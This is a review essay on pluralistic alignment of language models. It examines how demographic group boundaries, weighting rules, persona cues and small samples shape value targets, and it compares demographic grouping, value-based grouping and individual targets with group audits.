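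Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between Overton, steerable and distributional models with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are. An Overton model would describe all three positions. A steerable model, told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, would explain and follow that priority. A distributional model would give the three answers in those proportions.

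Each aim requires the developer to make a choice. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it, so someone has to set a threshold. They acknowledge that the choice of perspectives a model can adopt may be arbitrary, and that broad perspectives risk hiding differences among the people they describe. To match a distribution, a developer first has to choose a population, and it isn't clear which one is right for a general chatbot.

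Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that a developer has to name both an aim and a human reference, meaning the people whose recorded judgments define success. The reference can be a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both an aim and a human reference based on data, though some of the others are position papers that didn't need to. Several of the 29 had more than one target, which made 38 combinations of aim and reference. The reference was a subgroup in 14 of these, but none of them included a test of whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup.

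Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that all three aims are judged over many responses, while a user sees only one conversation. A chatbot that agreed with every user would reproduce the distribution of its users' opinions without ever showing anyone a different view. Naming a human reference doesn't solve this, because it specifies whose opinions the responses should match overall, not what any one person should hear.

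### The same opinions, divided differently

A population's answers are a mixture of its groups' answers. In Wu and Bodhwani's formula, the probability of an answer y in the whole population is

P(y) = w₁ × P₁(y) + w₂ × P₂(y) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(y)

where w is a group's share of the population and P₁(y), for example, is the probability that a member of group 1 gives the answer y. The formula holds if every person belongs to exactly one group and all the figures describe the same population.

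Suppose that groups A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a population, and that 70%, 40% and 20% of their members say yes to some policy. Support in the whole population is

0.6 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

Now suppose a developer merges B and C. The merged group is 40% of the population, and 35% of its members say yes, because (0.3 × 40% + 0.1 × 20%) / 0.4 = 35%. What happens to the target depends on how the developer combines the groups:

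| Rule | Three groups | B and C merged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each group by its population | 56% | 56% |
| Give each group equal weight | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| Use the support in the least supportive group | 20% | 35% |

Weighting by population gives the same result however the developer divides people into groups, because a merged group's weight is the sum of the weights of the groups it replaces. Equal weighting turns a majority against the policy into a majority for it. With three equally weighted groups, C has a third of the influence. After the merger, C makes up a quarter of a group that has half the influence, so its share falls to an eighth.

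Splitting a group has the opposite effect. If the developer divides A into two halves with identical opinions and leaves B and C separate, equal weighting gives (70 + 70 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 50%. Equal weighting therefore gives whoever draws the boundaries some control over the result. Wu and Bodhwani warn that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence without any change in human opinion.

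The last row of the table matters for rules that protect the worst-off group. Suppose a system may recommend a policy only if at least 30% of every group supports it. C blocks the policy when there are three groups, but the policy passes when there are two, even though C's members oppose it as much as before. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback to collect when a developer can't ask everyone. Part of its analysis uses a rule of this kind, dividing people into non-overlapping groups and setting a minimum average benefit for each. Merging two of those groups would replace two minimums with one, so a good result for one group's members could make up for a bad result for the other's.

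Equal weights and protected minimums can both be defensible. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish what people believe from how a system should act on those beliefs, and a tool for public deliberation might give small groups more prominence than their size alone would give them. But a developer who does this has to justify the choice of groups as well as the weighting rule.

#### What boundaries do to the other aims

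The table concerns a single figure for the whole population. If a steerable model has to represent each group separately, merging B and C replaces their targets of 40% and 20% with a shared target of 35%. A broad census category hides differences between its subgroups in the same way.

Group boundaries can also determine which views an Overton model includes. Suppose 40% of C hold a view that nobody else holds, and the developer includes any view held by at least 15% of some group. The view qualifies while C is a separate group, but after the merger only 10% of the combined group hold it, so the model can leave it out.

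Population weighting doesn't remove the need for groups, because a model can match the population total and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that reverses these figures still predicts the correct 50% for the whole population, so finding the error requires checking each group separately.

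### Overlapping groups and people left out

People usually belong to many groups at once, and the mixture formula fails when groups overlap. Suppose a town of 100 people has 60 union members and 60 churchgoers, and 20 people are both. A policy is supported by 32 of the 40 who are only union members, 20 of the 40 who are only churchgoers, and 2 of the 20 who are both. Support in the town is therefore 54%.

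Among all union members, 34 of 60 say yes, and among all churchgoers, 22 of 60 do. The formula then gives 0.6 × 34/60 + 0.6 × 22/60 = 56%, which counts the 20 people in both groups twice. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1.2, gives 46.7%, which is even further from the true share. Census counts of people who belong to a race "alone or in any combination" overlap in the same way.

The developer can restore the formula by using three groups: union members only, churchgoers only, and people who are both. But the number of groups grows quickly as traits are added. Five yes-or-no traits produce 32 combinations, many with few members.

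A scheme can also leave people out. Zhao and colleagues' two-party scheme omitted independents, so a mixture of its two groups wouldn't describe the American public. Suppose each party has 35% of the population, and a policy is supported by 80% of one party, 30% of the other and 40% of everyone else. Support averages 55% across the two parties but is 50.5% in the whole population.

### Small samples

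Small samples are already a problem for narrow census categories, and they can also reverse a value target. Zhao and colleagues trained each model on its group's most common answers and used a question for a group only if more than 30 of its members had answered it. This excludes the smallest samples but still allows errors. If 55% of a group would say yes to a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 31 members will have a majority for no about 29% of the time, and the model would then learn the opposite of what most of the group thinks.

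Rules that protect the least supportive group are especially sensitive to this noise. If ten groups each have exactly 50% support and 30 respondents are sampled from each, the lowest of the ten sample figures will be about 36% on average, so one group will nearly always seem to need protection. This minimum tends to fall further by chance as the number of groups increases.

One remedy that Wu and Bodhwani mention is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small group towards the average of a larger one. A simple version is

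estimate = λ × group's figure + (1 − λ) × wider average, where λ = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of respondents in the group, and k is a constant that is larger when groups tend to resemble each other. In the earlier example, a survey of 200 people would include 20 from C. If k is also 20, λ is 0.5, and the estimate for C is 38%, halfway between its own 20% and the population's 56%. With 200 respondents from C, the estimate would be 23%.

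Pooling reduces the average error across many groups, but it misrepresents a small group that really is unusual. Here it raises the estimate for C above the 30% minimum, so the policy passes even though only 20% of C supports it. If the developer instead pools C towards the 35% average for B and C together, the estimate is 27.5%, and C blocks the policy again. Even this statistical correction requires a decision about which groups belong together, which is why Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to state their pooling assumptions.

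They also recommend that researchers report how many people are in each group, compare coarse and fine groupings on the same questions, and check whether conclusions hold under other plausible groupings. Questions that different groups answer similarly are also useful, because a model that produces different answers for those groups is stereotyping.

### The cue as a second source of variation

Even when a developer has fixed the group boundaries and has good data for each group, the model's input must still specify which group it should represent. If a prompt does this, different cues for the same group often change the model's answers in different ways.

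Wu and Bodhwani propose a test of whether a cue moves the model in the right direction. It takes the distance between the model's answers and the group's before conditioning (adding the cue), and subtracts the distance afterwards:

Δ = D(answers without the cue, group's answers) − D(answers with the cue, group's answers)

A positive score means that the cue brought the model closer to the group. In an invented example, the distance is 0.20 without a cue, 0.25 with a label and 0.15 with a name, so the label scores −0.05 and the name +0.05. A developer who used the label could conclude that the model can't represent the group, while one who used the name could conclude that it can, even though both used the same model, people and survey.

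The model's answers are scored against the group's answers, so the group's boundaries also affect the score. Suppose the model says yes 50% of the time without a cue and 30% of the time with a label that could refer to B, to C or to both. For a yes-or-no question, we can measure distance as the difference between the shares of yes answers, and the score is how much the label reduces that distance. The same model answers then get different scores depending on the target group. If the target is the merged group, which says yes 35% of the time, the distance falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and the score is +0.10. If the target is C, at 20%, the score is +0.20. If the target is B, at 40%, the score is zero, because the model moves from ten points too high to ten points too low.

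Besides a positive score on one prompt, Wu and Bodhwani want the improvement to hold when the prompt is reworded. They also want the model's unrelated abilities to stay the same, and its answers to stay largely the same on questions where the groups hardly differ.

#### Training without a cue

A developer can avoid the cue by training a separate version of the model on each group's answers. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a one-line label in four small open models. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, they counted how often a model chose its own group's answer and how often it chose another group's. Without conditioning, both figures were 29.1%. With the label, they were 30.2% for the model's own group and 28.2% for the other group. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, they were 40.6% and 28.0%.

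The comparison favours training, which used tens of thousands of examples per group, and the team treats the label only as a minimum. The comparison still shows how little a label can achieve in models of this size.

Training helped some groups more than others. The models started out closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and the same amount of training roughly doubled that gap. They also started out closer to men than to women, but women gained about three times as much, and the models ended up closer to women. Training also changed how readily the models deferred to users on questions unrelated to the group, and these changes differed between groups. Removing the cue therefore leaves the group boundaries in place, and they determine who gets a version of the model and what side effects it has. Someone also has to classify each user to decide which version they get.

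### Demographic Pluralism

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, built a system in which most of these choices are visible. (Meng-Chen Wu is the first author of both this paper and the review with Bodhwani.) It estimates how a country would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. For each question, it works as follows:

1. A language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant. Age and gender are always included.
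2. The system lists every combination of the chosen traits and estimates each one's share of the population by multiplying the national figures for the separate traits.
3. A language model removes combinations that it considers unlikely to exist in that country, and the system rescales the remaining shares to add up to one.
4. For each remaining group, a language model writes a short persona and one to three different opinions that such a person might hold.
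5. A model answers the question once from each opinion, and the system averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

The team tested the system on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,088 questions from international surveys with answers from 131 countries, and separately on its health and environment questions. They compared answer distributions using Jensen–Shannon distance, which here runs from 0 (identical) to about 0.83 (no answers in common). The new system reduced this distance by 8% to 26% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the answers of models trained on texts from different communities.

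#### Three ways to weight the groups

Wu and colleagues combined the groups using population weights, equal weights, and "inverse" weights meant to favour small groups. Equal weighting was best overall, but its distance was always within 0.008 of that for population weighting. Weights matter only when groups give different answers, so the personas from large and small groups may have given similar answers.

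Inverse weighting was almost indistinguishable from equal weighting because it weights each group in proportion to one minus its share, which is close to one for nearly every group when there are many. In the team's example of a question asked in Belgium, 29 groups have shares from about 0.02% to 11.7%. Their inverse weights all lie between 3.2% and 3.6%, while equal weights would be 3.4%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when small groups count for substantially more than large ones.

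According to the mixture formula, population weighting would reproduce the country's answers exactly if all the shares and group estimates were right. Equal weighting did better, so some of the shares or estimates were wrong. The team suggests that the model's estimates are less accurate for larger groups, and reports correlations of −0.006 to 0.137 between a group's size and its error. But they calculated the error by comparing each group's predicted answers with the whole country's answers, not with the group's own. In the example with groups A, B and C, a perfect prediction of 20% for C would count as a 36-point error.

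For 79% of the groups, the team did have answers from real people with the same traits. They used these answers to show that writing several opinions per group instead of one reduced the distance to the group's own answers from 0.381 to 0.267. The same data could provide a better test of their explanation for the weights, although many of the groups must be small. Questions had 32 groups on average and as many as 599, so a survey of 1,000 people would have about 31 respondents per group in the average case and fewer than two in the extreme one.

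#### What the boundaries did in Belgium

The Belgian example shows how much an ordinary choice of categories can shift influence between groups. The system has only two age bands, 15–64 and 65 and over. People in the older band make up 24% of the population by weight but fill 13 of the 29 groups, so equal weighting gives them 45% of the influence. If the team had split the younger band in two and kept all the resulting groups, the older band's influence would have fallen to 29%.

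The filter for unlikely combinations also changed which groups were included. In the national figures that the system used, about 5.9% of Belgians are Muslim. The filter kept only four Muslim groups, none aged 65 or over and none with higher education, although Belgium has Muslim graduates and pensioners. As a result, Muslims' share fell to 2.5% when groups were weighted by population and rose to 13.8% when they were weighted equally. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude real minorities.

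#### Removing the groups or fixing the traits

The team removed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows the distance from the countries' real answers with equal weighting, where lower is better. In the last column, the system used all five traits for every question instead of only the relevant ones.

| Model and questions | Full system | No groups | One opinion per group | All five traits |
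|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.306 | 0.289 |
| Phi-3.5, all | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | 0.268 | 0.306 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-14B, all | 0.276 | 0.315 | 0.396 | 0.289 |
| Mistral-7B, health | 0.328 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.348 |
| Phi-3.5, health | 0.281 | 0.320 | 0.318 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, health | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.336 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-14B, health | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.327 | 0.350 |

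Without groups, the model wrote several opinions that people in the country might hold. This was worse than the full system in seven of the eight rows, so the groups usually helped. But on the full set of questions, about a third to two-thirds of the improvement over Modular Pluralism remained without them, so much of the benefit came from asking for several opinions.

Dividing people by all five traits made little difference on the full set of questions, but in every model it did worse on the health questions than not dividing them at all. A scheme that works for most subjects can evidently worsen results on a particular one, and a developer who tested only on the full set wouldn't notice.

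In another analysis, limited to questions where the team could apply every scheme it wanted to compare, using all five traits reduced Qwen2.5-7B's distance on health questions by 0.200 compared with using age and gender alone. The team warns against comparing this result directly with the earlier one, because they use different questions and comparisons. Both suggest that the choice of traits matters far more for health questions than for the full set, where the reduction was only 0.024, but they conflict on whether more traits are better.

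The wording of the personas also had an effect. When Qwen3-32B wrote the personas and opinions instead of the smaller Mistral-7B, the distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on the full set and from 0.255 to 0.310 on the health questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions in both cases. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that richer personas don't explain the system's success, but the increase on health questions is several times larger than any difference between the weightings. Part of that increase may come from the groups themselves, since only some could be matched between the two versions.

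Wu and Bodhwani classify the country, not the demographic group, as this system's human reference. The groups only help estimate the country's answers, so a developer can judge a grouping scheme by whether it reduces the error in that estimate. When the groups themselves are the reference, a developer can't make that check, because changing the boundaries also changes the answers the system has to match.

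## Whether value targets should still be defined by demographic group

A developer who builds a system to match a group's values has to choose a cue, which affects what the model attributes to the group, and a boundary, which determines who belongs to it. Tonneau and colleagues conclude from their experiments that models respond to linguistic signals rather than to stable demographic categories. They don't discuss value targets, but their conclusion suggests an argument from arbitrariness against basing such targets on groups at all:

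1. What a model attributes to a group depends on the cue.
2. No cue is the correct one, since each conveys other information too or fits only some of the group's members.
3. Therefore, the group has no single view for a system to match.

### Cues and boundaries

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first two steps are about the model and the third is about people. A model may give three different answers for a group because it has no stable representation of that group, even if the group's members have views that can be measured. A survey of those members records their views without a persona cue, so it can show which of the model's answers is closest. It can also show that one cue works better than another for a particular task, which weakens the second step.

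The argument is much stronger when the model supplies the target. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes persona prompting as a way to add the perspectives of less common groups to machine-labelled data. If a developer trains a system on such labels and never asks the group's members, a different persona cue would have produced a different target, and the developer would have no evidence of which was better.

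Surveys have weaknesses of their own. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the answers depend on the wording of the question, the order of the options and the date. More importantly for this argument, a survey can report a group's view only after someone has decided who is in the group. In the earlier Navajo example, a policy had the support of 60% of those who reported only Navajo, but 48% of everyone who reported Navajo alone or with another race. Suppose a model's answers imply 58% support with a label, 50% with a name and 45% with a conversation. Its errors, in percentage points, would be:

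| Cue | Compared with people who report only Navajo | Compared with everyone who reports Navajo |
|---|---|---|
| Label | −2 | +10 |
| Name | −10 | +2 |
| Conversation | −15 | −3 |

Better training could remove the differences between rows, which come from the model, but not the difference between columns. Even a perfect model would produce 60% for one boundary and 48% for the other, so the developer couldn't use its accuracy to choose between them.

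As with any category scheme, some boundaries still suit a purpose better than others. An adviser to a tribal government, for example, might include only enrolled members. The remaining argument is that a group's view depends on where its boundary is drawn, and that a developer needs a reason for drawing it there. How good that reason has to be depends partly on how much people's judgments vary with their demographics.

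### How much demographics explain

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Its regression separates the variation due to the text from the variation due to the rater's recorded traits. The traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variation in ratings. The highest figure came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. In the seven datasets with only standard demographics, the traits explained between 0.5% and 9.7%. By contrast, recorded traits, again including attitudes and behaviour, explained 72% of the variation in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election.

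Newer studies have also found that demographics explain a small share of the variation in annotators' judgments. In *PluriHarms* (2026), demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings of harm, or 6.9% when the regression allowed the traits to interact. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels for sexism to the tweets, which leaves 8% for demographics and everything else. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considered only disagreements about the same text, and found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of that variation in any of its three datasets.

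These percentages are shares of different totals. In one of Hu and Collier's datasets, on social bias, traits explained 3.1% of all the variance and the texts explained about 73%, so traits accounted for about 11% of what the texts left unexplained. Traits can explain a low share of the total simply because the texts differed greatly.

Groups can differ substantially on a question even when group membership explains little of the disagreement about it. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size answer yes. The variance of all the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance between the groups' averages is 0.1² = 0.01, so group membership explains only 4%. Yet a 20-point gap is large for an opinion poll, and here it reverses the majority. Knowing someone's group would help little in predicting their answer, but it would matter a great deal if a system had to match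 each group's average.

#### Predicting people and predicting averages

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to use demographics to predict individuals' ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people. Giving the model each person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions of how people seen in training would rate new texts. Giving it an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more, and adding the four traits to the ID made no substantial difference.

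For raters the model had not seen in training, adding demographic traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gains had come mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. Their traits had worked like an ID number, so the model had learned how particular people rate texts rather than how demographic groups do. All the raters were in the United States, and Orlikowski and colleagues note that an earlier study had found demographics more useful than IDs.

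Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that tests on individuals hide the value of demographic information. They divide each judgment into a baseline for the text, a shift associated with the person's demographics, and a personal remainder. Averaging over n people divides the variance of the remainder by n but preserves the shift. In the example with the 20-point gap, one person's answer is weak evidence about their group, but the averages of 100 people from each group would differ by 20 points, give or take about 14.

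Their results fit this explanation. Giving models a rater's demographic profile barely raised their accuracy for individuals, from 0.587 to 0.589, where guessing scores 0.5. But the mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for the average judgment of a group, and from 0.191 to 0.132 for the average of all raters.

Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with demographics. A model that sees only the text will probably give much the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its average will often be close to 0 or 1. Profiles that made the answers vary would move the average towards the middle, which can reduce the squared error even if the profiles are wrong. When the team converted the averages for all raters into a yes or no, accuracy rose only from 0.673 to 0.680, or to 0.690 if the model first reasoned about the profile. Shuffling the profiles among raters would show how much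 of the gain depends on having the right demographics.

### Keeping official categories

The main practical advantage of official categories is that governments, employers and pollsters already use them, so researchers can compare results between studies and over time. They also make discrimination visible. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes a dilemma for designers. A system that ignores race will reproduce the racial inequality in its data, and nobody can measure that inequality without racial statistics, but using racial categories helps to keep them in place.

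Using these categories for value targets is problematic because institutions created them for other purposes. Benthall and Haynes trace the American categories to laws about slavery, citizenship and segregation. From 1790, only a "free white person" could become a naturalized citizen. In 1922, the courts refused citizenship to a Japanese man because he was not Caucasian. The next year, they refused it to an Indian man because they decided he was not white, even though he was Caucasian. The 1890 census counted people with one Black grandparent as "quadroons", a category the next census dropped.

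*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) describes how a 1977 federal directive established five standard groups, which companies and schools then adopted too. Nobody drew these boundaries to group people by their values, so there is little reason to expect them to do it well.

The benefits of official categories therefore support using them to check a system more than to define its goals. To find out whether a chatbot gives Black users worse advice, an auditor needs to know which users are Black, but the chatbot doesn't need a target for what Black people think. Auditors still need to be careful about who assigned the categories. Hanna and colleagues discuss the journalists who found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The journalists got their data from a Florida sheriff's office, and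 one later said he didn't know how the office had determined each defendant's race.

Categories can also change the people they describe. Hanna and colleagues borrow the phrase "making up people" from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that people may change in response to learning how others classify them, which can in turn change the classification. A value target could have this effect. If a widely used assistant gave Hispanic users answers designed to match Hispanic opinion, some might come to see those answers as what people like them believe and answer the next survey accordingly. The results would then seem to support the target. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat later agreement between a system and a group as independent confirmation.

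### Letting people describe themselves

Self-identification gives people authority over how others describe them, and there is also a scientific argument for it. Hanna and colleagues distinguish several things that "race" can mean and suggest what each is suitable for studying:

| Meaning of race | Usual measurement | Suitable for studying |
|---|---|---|
| How people identify | Open question | Attitudes, voting, social networks |
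| What they choose on a form | Fixed list | Population change, disease rates |
| What others take them to be | Observer's judgment | Discrimination, segregation |
| What they think others take them to be | Question about others' views | Perceived discrimination |

Since value targets consist largely of attitudes, this table favours open self-descriptions over the fixed lists that most surveys use.

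It also shows that a system that recorded only self-descriptions could miss the groups that people discriminate against. Self-descriptions also partly depend on how others treat people. Hanna and colleagues cite research showing that how people identify can change with an arrest or with their social class. A group's average opinion can therefore change as people join or leave the group, even if nobody changes their mind.

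If every group gets equal weight, people could also gain influence by splitting their group into two with different names. To prevent this, someone has to decide which self-descriptions count as separate groups, and that takes back some of the authority that self-identification was supposed to give people.

### Grouping people by their judgments

If the aim is to represent different values, it seems natural to group people by what they value. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. To form groups, they took 100 profiles, selected the few that together best predicted everyone's ratings, and assigned each person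 to the one that fitted best.

These value-based groups predicted ratings better than the best single demographic trait did, with the same number of groups or fewer. For the safety of chatbot conversations, two groups did better than grouping people by country. Four groups did better than grouping by religiosity for hate speech and by political ideology for survey opinions. For the survey, one group consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method had no access to demographics. For chatbot safety, the groups cut across all the demographic categories.

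The comparison involves unequal amounts of information, because the method assigns people to groups using their own earlier ratings. That is reasonable for prediction, but it means a developer can't place anyone in a group without first collecting that person's judgments.

Finding groups in the data doesn't remove the boundary problem, because someone still has to choose how many groups there are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, but fixes the number of groups in advance. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a standard index of how well separated the groups are, which favours three groups for English-speaking annotators and two for Spanish-speaking ones. The paper argues for three for the Spanish speakers too, because one of the two groups combines annotators who answered yes to 7% of texts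 with others who answered yes to 89%. That reason is sensible, but it is a human judgment about which differences matter.

The number of groups affects a value target just as merging demographic groups does. In the English data, the group that answered yes most often had 49 of the 348 annotators. Weighting the groups equally would give this 14% of annotators a third of the influence.

Minimum standards for each group are also harder to justify when groups are defined by their members' judgments. One can argue that a system should not leave an ethnic minority badly served, because its members may have suffered discrimination. Merely agreeing with one another does not give people the same claim, and a minimum for every group would give a veto to any group with a sufficiently distinctive opinion. Wu and Bodhwani add that a pattern that predicts ratings well may not correspond to any real community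 or stable set of values. They recommend checking whether the groups reappear in new samples of the data and still predict answers to new questions.

#### Finding segregated groups

Benthall and Haynes suggest a related approach that still addresses discrimination. It would use statistical methods to find segregated groups from where people live and whom they know, without racial labels, and then apply fairness rules to those groups. This would target segregation, which they consider the mechanism that sustains racial inequality.

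Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the criticism of racial categories, but they consider it a serious mistake to replace race with categories that merely resemble it, because people will go on thinking in terms of race and acting on it. Groups based on housing may be the wrong ones for studying courts or schools. Hanna and colleagues also expect people to interpret the new groups as races, as many customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results.

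### Targeting individuals and auditing by group

The remaining option is to make individuals the target and use demographic groups only to check the results. Wu and Bodhwani come close to this when they write that demographic attributes are most defensible when used to define and audit a reference population, not as a guide to what a group thinks. This approach also avoids the essentialization that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson criticized in demographic personas.

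In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, value profiles were more informative about individuals than all their recorded demographics combined in four of the five datasets that had demographics, though two of those datasets were small. The exception was the American opinion survey, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. A person's actual ratings were usually more informative still. A developer who has predictions for individuals can average them over any group, so changing the group boundaries doesn't require building a new system.

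Sorensen and colleagues also give a moral argument. People don't choose the country or economic circumstances they are born into, but they can to some extent choose their values, so it may be fairer to represent them by values they endorse after reflection than by demographic group. Because a value profile is in ordinary language, the person it describes could read and correct it.

The drawback is that the system needs to know a great deal about each person. Orlikowski and colleagues' model made no useful predictions for people whose ratings it hadn't seen, and Park and colleagues' interviews took about two hours each. Users who provide little information would probably get default answers, which may suit the majority best. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge a privacy risk, since a profile is a guess about someone's values that the person may not want anyone to make. They suggest that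 people could instead write their own profiles or help create them in an interview.

Individual targets also aren't enough for decisions that apply to everyone. A website needs one rule for removing offensive posts, even if its operators know exactly what each user finds offensive. Giving each person one vote avoids the need for groups, but a majority can then always outvote a minority. A developer who wants to protect minorities has to say which ones, and so has to decide again where to draw group boundaries.

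Audits also require someone to choose demographic categories, but a poor choice does less damage there. *Are you sure?* (2025) shows how an audit can use demographics only at the end. It sorts annotators into four clusters by how uncertain a model is about their labels, then compares the clusters' demographic makeup. If the makeup is similar, the model counts as fair. An auditor who doubts the choice of categories can repeat the comparison with others without changing the system. If the categories had been part of the system's goal, the developer might have to retrain it.

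For judgments such as whether a text is offensive, the best-supported approach is therefore to define targets for individuals and audit the results by demographic group. The case for this is weaker for political opinions, where ideology is a strong predictor, and for systems that have little information about their users. In those situations, a group average may be the best available estimate of what an unknown person thinks, but developers should not treat it as the group's position.

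### What studies should report

The right cue and the right group boundary are usually not obvious, so several researchers want studies to show how much their results depend on both. Tonneau and colleagues call for evaluations that use several cues people plausibly encounter in real use and check what else each cue changes, such as length or reading level. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites their finding as directly relevant to the design of such tests. Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose a category scheme and how they assigned people to it.

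Wu and Bodhwani consider their check with other plausible groupings especially important when the differences between systems are smaller than the uncertainty in the human data. They also propose that a report on pluralistic alignment should state at least what the system is meant to do, whose judgments define success, and how the researchers sampled those people and collected their judgments. It should also state how the researchers obtained the model's answers and which measure they used.

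In the invented Navajo example, researchers following these recommendations would publish all six errors, which range from 15 points too low to 10 points too high. A study that used only the label and people who report only Navajo would have found an error of 2 points. The range isn't a confidence interval. Researchers can widen it by adding an unrealistic cue or narrow it by leaving out an inconvenient one, so they should choose the cues and groupings before they see the results. They should also say which combination best matches the intended use. For instance, if a chatbot's users rarely state their race, the results for labels deserve less weight.

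Wu and Bodhwani's other check, which uses questions on which groups hardly differ, requires large samples. With 30 respondents in each of two groups and opinion evenly split, the margin of error for the difference is about 25 points, so a survey could easily miss a real gap of 15 points. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about 4 points, and a finding of no difference is much stronger evidence that the groups hardly differ.
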